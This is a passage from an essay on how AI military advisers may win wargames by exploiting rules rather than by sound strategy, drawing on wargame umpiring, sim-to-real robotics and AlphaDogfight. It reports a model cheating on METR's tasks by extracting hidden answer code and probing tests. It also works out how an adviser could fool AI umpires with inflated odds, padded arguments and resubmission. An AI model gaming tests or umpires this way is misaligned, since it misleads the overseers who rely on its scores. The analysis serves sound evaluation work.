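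The best evidence of how much exploits can affect such a score comes from software tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids as cheating, and Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face.

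| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

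The way exploits are scored can also decide which version ranks higher. Suppose version X solves 60 of 100 exercises honestly, while version Y solves 50 honestly and wins 25 by exploits. Y leads 75 to 60 if exploits count as successes, but X leads 60 to 50 if they count as failures. Discarding the exercises won by exploits leaves Y with 50 successes in 75, or 67 percent, which still beats X's 60 percent. This helps Y because the discarded exercises are mostly ones it could not solve honestly.

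A wargame staff is in a worse position than METR, whose reviewers know what to look for because its tasks forbid certain strategies. The fuel truck tactic breaks no rule, and a staff that doesn't notice it will count the win as a success.

Computing the ranking with and without doubtful wins would show how much it depends on them, but only for exploits that someone detects. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Developers who keep rejecting versions with visible exploits run a similar risk, since they will keep versions whose exploits nobody notices. METR observed models cheating, but nobody has shown that a military adviser was chosen because it cheated.

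### A goal written into the prompt

A model can also pursue a victory condition simply because the prompt contains one. The nuclear wargame by League and Dawson begins with a border dispute between Red and Blue. In the first version, the players set their own agendas and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players defused the crisis without any demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis ended in nuclear use.

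An objective of that kind specifies what Red should achieve but not what it should avoid, much like the written half of a wargame's victory conditions. That may be why the players changed course. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their three cases cannot establish the cause. Unlike Payne's game, where nuclear use was nearly universal, theirs gave players no specified goals in the first two versions and let them write their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. A direct test would run all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or free text, many times each.

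Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the models' training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve at length, but there is little writing on how to end a nuclear war. The two explanations are compatible, since an explicit goal might bring out what the models learned from those texts.

Their larger complaint is that games between language models are a "category error". They see a wargame as a way to study how people judge and decide under pressure, not as a search for the best move. Its main product is therefore the reasoning that players explain in the debrief. Games between models produce data about models, from which we can learn little about how people would behave in a war.

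This objection is valid against reading such a game as a forecast. It is weaker against using the game to test an adviser, because a staff that plans to consult a model needs data about that model. The score is still poor evidence that the adviser's plan is good, because a win against a Red played by another model shows only that the plan beats that model.

Cohen (2026) makes a similar case in an opinion piece, *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*. She writes that professional designers generally care more about the process of a game than its result, and that language models tend to misunderstand why people play games. If she is right about the designers, exploits should do little harm in their games, because nobody puts much weight on who won. But automated training and ranking need a number, and a game's result is much easier to record than the reasoning that led to it.

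A staff can test an adviser for this by running the same crisis three times, first with no goal, then with the goal alone, and then with the goal and its usually unwritten limits stated. An adviser that keeps to the limits only when they are stated is following the wording of the exercise. There is some evidence that a stated goal changes what models do, but it comes from very few runs.

### When the officers are graded too

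An exercise score can also influence an adviser through the people who use it. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, a test for colonels and Navy captains who are candidates for their first star. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) describes six versions, based on internal plans that Fox News had reviewed and the Pentagon had not yet confirmed. The Army plans to give about 900 colonels a written assessment and a digital wargame. The Navy plans to give about 308 captains a written test and a two- to three-hour wargame at the Naval War College. In some versions an AI-powered adversary responds to the officer's moves. Anews' *Pentagon chief announces new test for promotions to general* (2026) adds that the Joint Staff's version, for 50 to 60 students, will end with an in-person, AI-enabled phase.

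The first tests should take place from February to June 2027. The Pentagon hasn't decided how much they will count, and says that performance reports will remain the main basis for promotion.

In these plans AI serves as the opponent or the testing platform, so the effect on advisers is an inference. Officers will probably prepare with whatever tools they have, and an officer whose career is at stake will value an adviser that helps him win the game. If developers then train the adviser on users' ratings, they are indirectly training it on the exercise score. Neither the officer nor the developer has to know that a winning plan was an exploit, whereas a staff officer planning a real attack would have a reason to ask whether fuel trucks can stop tanks.

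The strength of this pressure depends on who does the grading. Evaluators who watch an officer play in person can mark him down for a ridiculous plan, but software that scores a digital game would probably accept it. If the Army used one game for all 900 colonels, tips about it would have months to spread. Rising scores between February and June among officers with similar records would suggest that this had happened, although later candidates would also have had more time to study.

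### AI umpires as a target

Some exercises now use a language model as the umpire, which gives an adviser something new to exploit. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much these umpires' rulings vary, using 378 player actions from nine games of one exercise. The exercise was about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Players state an action's chance of success and list points for and against it. The umpire sets a target number, and a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds.

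Epstein kept every die roll fixed and had AI umpires rule on the actions again. Under a method he calls Semi-Rigid, the umpire starts from the rulebook's number and may adjust it. Under Free, the umpire sets the number itself. He ran Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as umpires, each more than once under both methods.

| Umpire | Outcomes changed on a re-run, Semi-Rigid | Outcomes changed on a re-run, Free |
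|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed the rulings by only about 3 percentage points more than re-running the same model did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, covers a single exercise and includes no human umpires, so it shows how much rulings vary but not which were right. Epstein also runs a consultancy that sells exercises. The players followed a fixed script and none tried to exploit an umpire, so the three exploits below are inferences from the exercise's rules and Epstein's figures.

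Overstating the odds is the simplest. Under the exercise's original rulebook, a player who states a chance of c percent gets the target number

round((100 − c)/5) + 1.

The die roll plus a modifier must reach this number. The modifier is the number of points listed for the action minus the number listed against it, limited to 3 either way, plus a resource adjustment that the table below omits. A roll of 1 always fails.

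| Stated chance | Points for minus points against | Lowest roll that succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 13 | 40% |
| 40% | +3 | 10 | 55% |
| 80% | 0 | 5 | 80% |
| 80% | +3 | 2 | 95% |

So an action that would really work 40 percent of the time succeeds 95 percent of the time if the adviser claims an 80 percent chance and lists three more advantages than drawbacks. An adviser trained on results would learn to overstate the chance and list extra advantages for every action. Even the scripted players, which had no incentive to do this, stated an average chance of 58.5 percent and got 74.3 percent under the rulebook.

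Epstein points out that rigid adjudication in professional wargames lacks this weakness because its tables don't depend on what the player claims. An AI umpire that starts from his rulebook does have it. Under Semi-Rigid, the correlation between the stated odds and the target number was −0.93 for Gemini and about −0.6 for Opus, where −1 would mean that the umpire simply followed the player's figure. Under Free, it was between −0.14 and −0.41. Letting the umpire decide for itself therefore weakens the reward for inflated odds, but makes the rulings much noisier.

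An umpire that ignores the player's number still reads the player's argument, so persuasive wording could help. Studies that Epstein cites found that AI judges favour longer answers and text they wrote themselves. An adviser might therefore gain an advantage by padding its argument, or because it runs on the same model as the umpire. Organisers could check for this by having another program rewrite every action in the same plain style, then comparing the rulings on the original and rewritten versions.

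An adviser that can resubmit failed actions would benefit from the umpire's inconsistency. Opus, ruling under Free, failed 98 of the 378 actions, and a re-run changed about 60 outcomes. If half of those changes went from failure to success, about three in ten failed actions would succeed when resubmitted, even with the same die roll. Under Semi-Rigid, about one in twenty would. Allowing a new roll as well would help far more, since an action with a 60 percent chance succeeds 84 percent of the time in two tries. If the adviser instead practises beforehand against a copy of the umpire, only wording that the umpire consistently favours will carry over, because the real umpire rules afresh and may not repeat a lucky ruling.

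Little of this would show in the totals. When Epstein replaced the rulebook with a panel of four AI umpires, 40 outcomes changed, but successes rose only from 271 to 279. Disagreement within the panel did not indicate which rulings were fragile, and none of the umpires ever reported being unsure.

An adviser might need to sway only a few rulings to change an exercise's conclusion. One of the published findings, that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work, was based on 15 rulings and changed whenever an umpire ruled a second time. Another was based on 190 rulings and changed in only one repeat of one of its nine games. Epstein recommends reporting the number of rulings behind each conclusion, which would also show where a persuasive adviser could do the most damage.

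### Training on one set of rules and testing on another

None of the studies described so far trained an adviser on one set of exercise rules and then tested it on another, though such a study may exist. COA-GPT wrote plans for one scenario, and AGAMOTTO's first agents trained for one task in one village. Eurisko won under changed rules, but its second fleet was designed after the organisers published them.

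Rule sets can differ in many ways, so a first test should change only one, such as the length of a turn. In the earlier crossing example, daily turns favour the open route and six-hour impulses favour the covered one. Researchers could train one adviser on daily turns and another on impulses, then have both advise under impulses. The first would recommend the open route and succeed 51 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the second. If the two did equally well, turn length would not explain the first adviser's score.

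Both advisers would need the new game's written rules, since without them the first adviser might do badly only because it misread an unfamiliar format. Neither should train further on the game, since the first adviser might then do well by learning its exploits.

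## What robotics knows about plans that work only in simulation

Roboticists regularly train under one set of rules and test under another, a kind of test that is missing for military advisers. They often train a robot's policy (the program that turns sensor readings into actions) in a simulator, because a simulator runs faster than real time and simulated crashes damage nothing. Then they run the same policy on the real robot to see how much worse it does, a loss called the sim-to-real gap.

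Part of the gap arises because the policy learns the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator handles contact badly, a policy may learn to push along a wall that would stop a real robot. If it sets friction too low, the policy learns movements too weak for the real joint. If it reports every position exactly, the policy learns to react to differences that no real sensor could detect. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a 2021 review, credits Koos and colleagues with the hypothesis that the best solutions in simulation often rely on whatever the simulator models poorly. The selection arithmetic for wargame plans would lead us to expect this.

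### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that find their way indoors. Each agent starts in an unfamiliar building, receives camera images and the distance and direction of a goal, and must stop within 20 centimetres of that goal. The researchers trained each agent for 500 million steps in Habitat, a simulator that had hosted a public competition on this task.

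In the Habitat simulator, an agent that walked into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many game engines work this way because it makes control smoother for human players. The agents learned to cut corners by sliding, which raised their scores. A successful run earned the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end. An agent that slid around an obstacle could therefore be scored as if it had gone straight through. On a real robot, the bump sensors force a stop at the first contact.

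To find out how much this mattered, the researchers scanned a real room, 6.5 by 10 metres, and loaded the scan into Habitat. Nine agents with different cameras and training settings then ran the same routes in the room and in its simulated copy. There were three layouts of cardboard obstacles, with five routes in each and three attempts per route, so the agents made 405 runs in the real room, which took about 40 hours. The researchers calculated the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores, which is near 1 when simulated scores predict real ones well and near 0 when they don't predict them at all.

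With the competition's settings, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was 0.18. Nearly every agent reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. For the path score, the correlation was 0.603, and simulation ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

The researchers then tried Habitat with and without sliding, at eleven levels of simulated motor noise, and looked for the setting with the highest correlation. The best setting, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and left only five pairs in the wrong order. The competition settings also had no motor noise, so the improvement came from turning off sliding. Path scores for three of the nine agents illustrate the change.

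| Agent | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera, trained without sliding | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Depth estimated from colour, trained with sliding | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The three agents score equally well in the simulator with sliding, but one is clearly better than the others in the real room. That agent also scores highest in the simulator without sliding.

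Turning off sliding made the simulation a better test, but it is less clear that it made the robots better. In the real room, the three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. Those six had also trained with motor noise, so the difference may not be due to sliding alone. But a staff that repairs a wargame should likewise expect more trustworthy rankings right away and better plans only later, if at all.

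The figure of 0.844 is also less certain than it looks. With only nine agents, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, and Kadian and colleagues chose the setting and measured its success on the same nine agents in the same room. There was still a good reason to turn off sliding, whatever the correlations showed, because a real robot stops when it hits a wall.

Even a known flaw can survive for years. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) describes turning sliding off in experiments so that agents could not exploit it. But Habitat still has sliding on by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports a check of the public code for several navigation methods, one of which, FGPrompt, never turned sliding off. Running that code with the recommended settings confirmed that FGPrompt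 both trained and tested with sliding. Habitat builds its settings from several files, so the sliding setting is easy to miss.

### Matching the simulator to the robot

The obvious remedy is to correct the simulator with real measurements. Engineers send the robot known commands, record how it moves, and adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays until the simulator reproduces the recording. Then they retrain the policy. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* lists this among the early suggestions, along with building the simulator from real sensor data and adding noise to the simulated sensors and motors.

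Calibration can fail even when the measurements are careful. Kadian and colleagues tested motor noise taken from motion-capture recordings of the same type of robot, yet the simulator predicted best with that noise set to zero. They suspect that the recordings did not reflect conditions in their room. The scan of the room also mattered, as the correlation fell by 23 percent when they deleted 5 percent of the triangles in the scanned surfaces.

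Another approach is to learn where the simulator is wrong. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes this as connecting a slow but accurate test, the real robot, with a fast but only partly accurate one, the simulator. Engineers run a few controllers on the real robot and measure how far each departs from its simulated behaviour. They use the results to build a model that estimates how well an untested controller would transfer to the real robot. They then search for controllers that score well in simulation and are also predicted to transfer well. This needs far fewer real trials than testing every controller, but the estimate is least reliable for controllers unlike those already tested.

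### Varying what the simulator may have wrong

Nick Jakobi's work in the 1990s started from the view that a simulator need not be accurate everywhere. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) used a detailed simulation of a small two-wheeled robot, built from measurements, to test whether the right treatment of noise would help evolved controllers work on the real machine. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) separated the features of a simulation that model something real, which the behaviour needs, from those that result only from how the programmer wrote the simulation. If the features in the second group change at random from trial to trial, a controller that depends on them will keep failing in training, and evolution will discard it. The real features should vary a little too, so that the controller can cope with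 small errors in the model.

Domain randomisation applies a similar idea to the simulator's parameters. Engineers choose a range for each quantity they are unsure of, such as the weight of a ball, the friction in a motor or the delay before a command takes effect. They train the policy across many simulators with values drawn from those ranges and keep the version that does best on average.

In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) compared training on varied simulators with training on a single standard one. They used two machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on the single simulator solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they succeeded in only two trials with the ball, out of 40 per policy, and in none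 with the pole. Most policies trained on varied simulators worked on the real machines without further training. Unrealistic friction in the simulator may explain the failures with the ball, though the researchers did not test this.

Randomisation can also have drawbacks. A rival method in the same experiments, which concentrated on the hardest variants, did better when friction was low but worse in the standard simulator. Randomisation prepares a policy only for the variation that the engineers thought to include.

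Engineers can also use several different simulators. In *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior*, Buckingham and Bongard (2017) imagine a series of increasingly realistic simulators, ending with the physical world. Robots that do well at one stage move to the next, and data from each stage is used to improve the one before. A policy that relies on an error in how one simulator models contact will probably fail in the next, unless both share the error.

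### How far a simulator overrates its best policy

Muratore and colleagues also estimated how much of a policy's simulated score comes from the search having fitted itself to the simulators it happened to train on. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of policy θ in a simulator with parameters ξ, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average score over n simulators drawn at random. They define the simulation optimisation bias as

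b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)].

The first term is the score of the policy that does best on a sample of simulators, averaged over samples. The second is the truly best policy's score over all possible simulators. The bias is never negative, because the policy that does best on a sample scores at least as high there as the truly best policy, whose sample score is correct on average.

Suppose the floor is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Policy A scores 10 on a slippery floor and 0 on a rough one, policy B does the reverse, and policy C scores 6 on both. C is the best policy overall, because it averages 6 and the others average 5. A developer who trains on one random floor will always find a policy that scores 10, so the bias is 4. With two random floors, half the time the floors match and the winner scores 10. Otherwise C wins with 6. The winning score averages 8, so the bias is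 2. With three floors, the bias is 1.5.

For a real robot nobody can calculate the bias exactly, so the researchers estimate a related quantity with this procedure:

1. Draw a set of simulators at random and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw fresh sets of simulators. For each set, train a reference policy, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference policy on the reference policy's own simulators, with identical starting positions and noise, and record how much better the reference does.
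4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the average difference.
5. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, start again with more simulators. Otherwise stop and use the candidate.

A small difference means that a policy trained on the new simulators would gain little, so the candidate does not depend much on the simulators it trained on. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* points out that this estimate needs no trials on a real robot, unlike the correlation that Kadian and colleagues measured. It takes a lot of computing time, because every round trains several policies that nobody will use. A more serious limit is that the real robot must lie within the range of simulators that the engineers drew from, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee.

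### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

The closest military example is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in 2019 and 2020. Eight teams wrote programs to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's entry, describe the rules. The simulated guns fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

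(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

so a shot from 500 feet did five times as much damage as one from 2,500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. Nothing in these rules appears to penalise a near collision, and a report on the final, the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), compared the fighting to playing chicken.

This formula decided the final between the two leading programs. When two aircraft fly straight at each other at a constant speed and keep their aim, 23 percent of the possible damage comes in the last 300 feet, when they are between 800 and 500 feet apart. Lockheed's program usually broke off at about 800 feet to get into a better position, while Heron's kept coming. Lockheed's scored 7 percent more shots, but from farther away, and lost 16–4. In many of its defeats, Heron's aircraft finished with little health. Pope and colleagues,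 who built Lockheed's program, suspect that it undervalued a quick kill because they had trained it with aircraft that could absorb ten times the normal damage. They think its caution would suit a pilot who wants to survive.

The programs also had perfect information. The simulator gave them the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise, and they could act 50 times a second. To hit, a program had to keep its nose within about a degree of its target, so a sensor error of that size could spoil most shots. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, names perfect information as an unrealistic feature of the programs' success against pilots.

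Running Lockheed's program on a different computer could turn a win into a loss. Different graphics processors gave slightly different answers to the same calculation, by about one part in a million, and at 50 decisions a second these differences added up. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places in training. Since results could change between two computers running the same simulation, they might also change in a real aircraft.

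DARPA's next programme moved the software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 for testing. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights, which used simulated adversaries and weapons, to early December 2022. In a statement DefenseScoop printed, the programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team had met no major issues but had found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". The Air Force Research Laboratory, which also flew programs on the aircraft, says its team could update them from flight data and fly them again within hours.

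In 2023 an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

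By the formula from the trials, 84 percent of the damage in a perfect head-on pass comes at distances under 2,000 feet, so the real aircraft never entered the range where Heron's program had made most of its kills. That was a sensible precaution, but the flights therefore could not show whether the tactic would work. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, gives no win rates either. The flights are good evidence that a learned program can control a fighter safely under supervision, but it is still unknown how much of the 5–0 score would carry over to real combat.

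### What a staff can borrow

A military staff can measure transfer in much the same way. It can score a dozen plans, including some mediocre ones, in its usual wargame, score them again in a slower game with more detailed rules and expert umpires, and see whether the rankings agree. If they do not, the staff should look for a rule in the usual game that favours the plans that dropped most, as sliding did in Habitat. Testing only the winning plan would show that its score fell, but not whether another plan should have won. The comparison will miss flaws that both games share, such as a bad halting rule, which would lead both to make the same mistake about the fuel trucks.

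The estimate that Muratore and colleagues devised can also be made without fighting a war. A staff could have its adviser develop a plan across many versions of the rules, with different combat tables and turn lengths, and then measure how much better a plan tailored to new versions does on them than the original. A large difference would mean that the original plan was fitted to the versions it was developed on.

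Randomising numbers will not expose a rule whose form is wrong, however. Engineers can vary a motor's friction because it is a number, but whether an agent slides along a wall is a yes-or-no feature, and someone has to notice that it matters before anyone can vary it. The halting rule in the port example is similar. Suppose that a fraction q of the games let tanks drive through trucks, so that both plans score only their merits in those games. Using the first section's scores, the truck plan then averages 80 − 50q and the mining plan 65 − 5q, so the mining plan scores higher only if q is more than a third. A designer who doubted the halting rule that much would probably have rewritten it already.

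An enemy also learns, unlike a wall or a motor. The pilot who lost 5–0 had partly adapted within an afternoon. He lasted longer in the fifth fight, when he stopped flying into the early head-on passes and manoeuvred hard to prolong it. The teams prepared their programs for varied opponents, and Lockheed's trained against thirty as well as against itself. But all these opponents fought under the same gun rule, so more training against them could make a program better at head-on attacks without revealing that such attacks might be suicidal in a real aircraft.

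The largest difference is that roboticists can repeat the real trial. The experiment with the nine navigators took 405 real runs over the same few routes and risked only scratches to a robot. A war plan can be tried only once, and both armies are different afterwards.

### Substitutes for the real trial

Field exercises can test individual parts of a wargame. An army could send a tank company down a road with empty trucks parked across it and time the delay. If the delay were ten minutes, the test would show that the game's full-day halt is wrong. Such tests are especially useful for movement, communication and the time it takes to pass on orders, since these work much the same whether or not anyone is shooting.

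A whole campaign is harder to test realistically. Troops in an exercise do not fear for their lives, and the organisers calculate casualties instead of observing them. Safety rules also keep units out of the most dangerous situations, as the minimum distance did for the X-62A. A plan may therefore win a field exercise by exploiting its artificial conditions. Field trials are also too expensive for a staff to test every plan, so the approach in *Crossing the Reality Gap* is a good model for using them. The staff would try a few very different plans in the field, note which kinds did worse than their wargame scores suggested, and then mistrust similar plans.

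Data from past campaigns have the advantage of coming from real fighting. A designer could correct a combat table with half of the engagements that Lawrence used and check it against the other half. Kadian and colleagues did not split their nine agents in this way. But the historical record covers only what commanders chose to do, usually once, and an optimising program will often propose something that no commander has tried. No archive is likely to contain a case of fuel trucks holding up an armoured division for three days, for example. The record can therefore correct the ordinary entries in a combat table but can leave the plan that most needs checking untested.

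## Telling a rule exploit from a strategic insight

The Japanese navy's rehearsal for Midway, described earlier, produced both a game artifact and a real warning, and the officials dismissed both. Rubel, whose account has one sunk carrier rather than two, thinks the umpires were right to put it back, because level bombing had rarely hit ships and the hit came only from an unlikely die roll. Someone also asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were raiding Midway. The planners seem to have ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise and they had no time to write another. A month later, American carriers were waiting north-east of Midway.

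Hanson (2016) objects in *Improving Operational Wargaming* that the officials twice rejected inconvenient results and so prevented any meaningful analysis. He and Rubel could both be right, since umpires can cancel a freak result and still record why.

The same difficulty arises with plans. A rule exploit and a strategic insight, meaning an unexpected winning move that works because of something true of the real situation, both look like odd moves that win. How odd a move looks to an expert is therefore a poor guide. A staff can do better with six steps:

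1. Trace the win back to the decisions and rulings that caused it.
2. Name the fact about war that would make the plan work outside the game.
3. Change one rule at a time and see whether the plan still wins.
4. Replay the plan under another model or another umpire.
5. Let an opponent who knows the plan answer it.
6. Look for a field trial or a historical parallel.

### From the win back to its cause

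Rubel suggests treating a wargame as artificial military history and studying it with the method that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *Kritik*, or critical analysis. The historian establishes the facts, traces effects back to their causes and then judges the means. In the port game, the facts are that the Red division halted three times. The cause is a rule that stops any unit next to an enemy. The means were unarmed trucks, which would not have stopped real tanks. Rubel insists on tracing the causes because a list of events from a simulation has no meaning until someone knows which decisions and rulings produced them.

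Clausewitz accepted that analysis has limits, and treated the outcome of a real battle as evidence of factors the critic could not explain. Rubel rejects this approach for games. For example, a game might give a missile an 80 percent chance of hitting, although its machinery works 99 percent of the time. The 19-point difference represents factors the designer did not model, such as a crew's mistakes or a brilliant evasive turn by the target ship. If the missile misses, the analyst can trace the miss only to a die roll, because the game did not simulate any maneuver by the ship's captain that the analyst could study.

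Clausewitz judged Napoleon's decision to make peace with Austria in 1797 first in the context of the Italian campaign and then in the context of the wider strategic situation. Game analysts can seldom widen the context this way, because designers often simplify the politics so that the fighting can start, as they did in the Global War Game of 2000.

Once the staff knows the cause, someone should explain the win in a sentence that contains no term from the rulebook. An engineer can check the claim that "engineers need hours to clear a minefield under fire." A tank officer can check the claim that "tanks halt beside fuel trucks" and would find it false. This test can miss an exploit, because people and language models are good at inventing reasons afterwards. For example, "Red's crews would fear an explosion" sounds plausible, but a tank officer would reject it. The test can also reject an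 insight, since a plan may work before anyone understands why. It helps to ask an expert who hasn't seen the plan and doesn't know which answer the staff wants.

### Changing the game

Replaying the game with one change shows what the win depends on. The staff can change how the game rounds odds, how long a turn lasts or when play ends, or they can count a cost the game left out. In the earlier crossing example, shortening the turn reversed the advice. The table gives invented chances of success for three plans in the port game.

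| Version of the game | Fuel trucks on the road | Landing at high tide | Keeping aircraft grounded at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Tanks may drive through trucks | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| Six-hour turns | 45% | 85% | 80% |
| Landing three hours later | 90% | 15% | 80% |

The truck plan collapses, as it should. But the landing plan also collapses, because boats run aground when the tide falls. The tide is a threshold in the real harbour, so the plan is fragile without being an exploit. When a small change ruins a plan, the staff therefore has to ask whether the threshold exists outside the game. A bridge's weight limit does, and the edge of a column in a combat results table does not. (A fragile insight may still be a bad plan if nobody can be sure of landing on time.)

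The plan to ground aircraft holds up in all four versions, but only because they all use the same outdated figure for flying at night, similar to the one in the Naval War College's old simulation.

Two rules can also each be enough to produce the same win. If the trucks stop tanks through the halting rule and through a rule that opposing units can't enter the same hex, the plan still wins when the staff removes either rule alone. The staff has to remove both to see that the plan depends on them.

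Chance limits this method too. A staff needs about 80 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of noticing that a plan's success rate has dropped from 80 to 60 percent. A computer can easily do that many, but a game with human players can be run so few times that it can show only very large effects.

### Changing the model and the opponent

A second model is most useful when different people built it from different data. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, used one to test an idea about U-boat tactics in the Second World War. The most successful German captains slipped through a convoy's escorts and sank ships at close range. Scientists at the British Admiralty worried that a pack under one commander could sink more by staying outside the escorts and firing salvoes of long-range torpedoes at the whole convoy. Lloyd and colleagues calibrated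 their simulation to two convoy battles of the winter of 1942–43 and found that the pack could indeed have sunk more ships this way.

The agreement carries some weight, because the simulation used evidence that the scientists lacked. But the U-boat force never adopted the salvo tactic, so the model's data included no battle of that kind. Two models can also share an error, such as a bad halting rule.

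Counting how often a result recurs across different games is a poor substitute for a proper replay. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more often it emerged. In practice, it was counting comments from the same senior experts, who attended one game after another.

Convoys also show why a plan should be tested against an informed opponent. Wartime analysts favoured large convoys for a reason that didn't depend on any game's rules. If four convoys combine and pool their escorts, the area inside the screen becomes four times as large but its perimeter only doubles. The escorts are then twice as close together, and a U-boat has half the chance of getting between them. The geometry is sound, but the argument assumes that the U-boat needs to get between the escorts. A pack firing from outside the screen would gain from a large convoy, since more of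 its torpedoes would hit something. An analyst who only asked whether the argument held at sea might have missed this, but a player commanding the U-boats would have had a strong reason to find it.

Testing a plan against an informed opponent can mislead in other ways. A plan that relies on surprise will lose to someone who has read it, even if the surprise would work in a war, so the staff should also test it against a capable opponent who hasn't. An opponent bound by the same rules may be unable to counter an exploit, or may be able to counter it only with another exploit, as when Eurisko designed a ship to hunt enemy lifeboats.

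Field trials and historical parallels are the most valuable evidence when they exist, because they don't depend on the game. But a staff looking for a precedent can nearly always find one. A fair search starts with a description of the plan, then includes similar cases that failed as well as those that worked.

### The Western Approaches Tactical Unit

The usual example of a game that produced an insight comes from the Western Approaches Tactical Unit in Liverpool. *The Wargame That Revealed a Nazi U-Boat Tactic* (Parkin, 2020) gives the standard account. At the start of 1942, Gilbert Roberts, a retired naval officer, and his staff from the Women's Royal Naval Service replayed a recent convoy battle on the floor. Most people believed U-boats fired from outside the convoy, but one of the ships sunk had been in the middle. Roberts telephoned Admiral Max Horton, who commanded British submarines,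 and asked whether he would ever have crept in among the ships during the First World War. Horton replied that it was the only way to press home an attack.

That night the staff worked out that the U-boat must have come in from behind on the surface, fired, and dived. They then had the escorts sweep around the convoy in the game, and the escorts found the U-boat. The commander-in-chief, Admiral Percy Noble, had been openly sceptical, but after watching a demonstration the next day he had the tactic, called Raspberry, sent to the fleet.

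On this account, Raspberry passes almost every test. It rests on a fact about submarines that an outside expert confirmed, and escorts used the tactic at sea. But Carlson (2025), in *Western Approaches Tactical Unit*, disputes much of the story. Carlson belongs to a group that publishes naval wargames, and his evidence comes from Admiralty files and other officers' biographies. He points out that both popular books on the unit draw mainly on memoirs Roberts wrote some twenty years after the war, so they are not independent sources.

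Carlson argues that Raspberry was a modified version of Buttercup, a manoeuvre that Commander Frederic Walker, an anti-submarine specialist, had already devised for his escort group. Both sent escorts to search after an attack. Raspberry extended the search to the whole perimeter and had escorts use ASDIC, the British sonar, before searching by eye. It took more than a month to develop, and escorts seem to have first used it in May 1942. The Navy cancelled it a year later. Its replacement kept the full perimeter but put the search by eye first, as Buttercup had.

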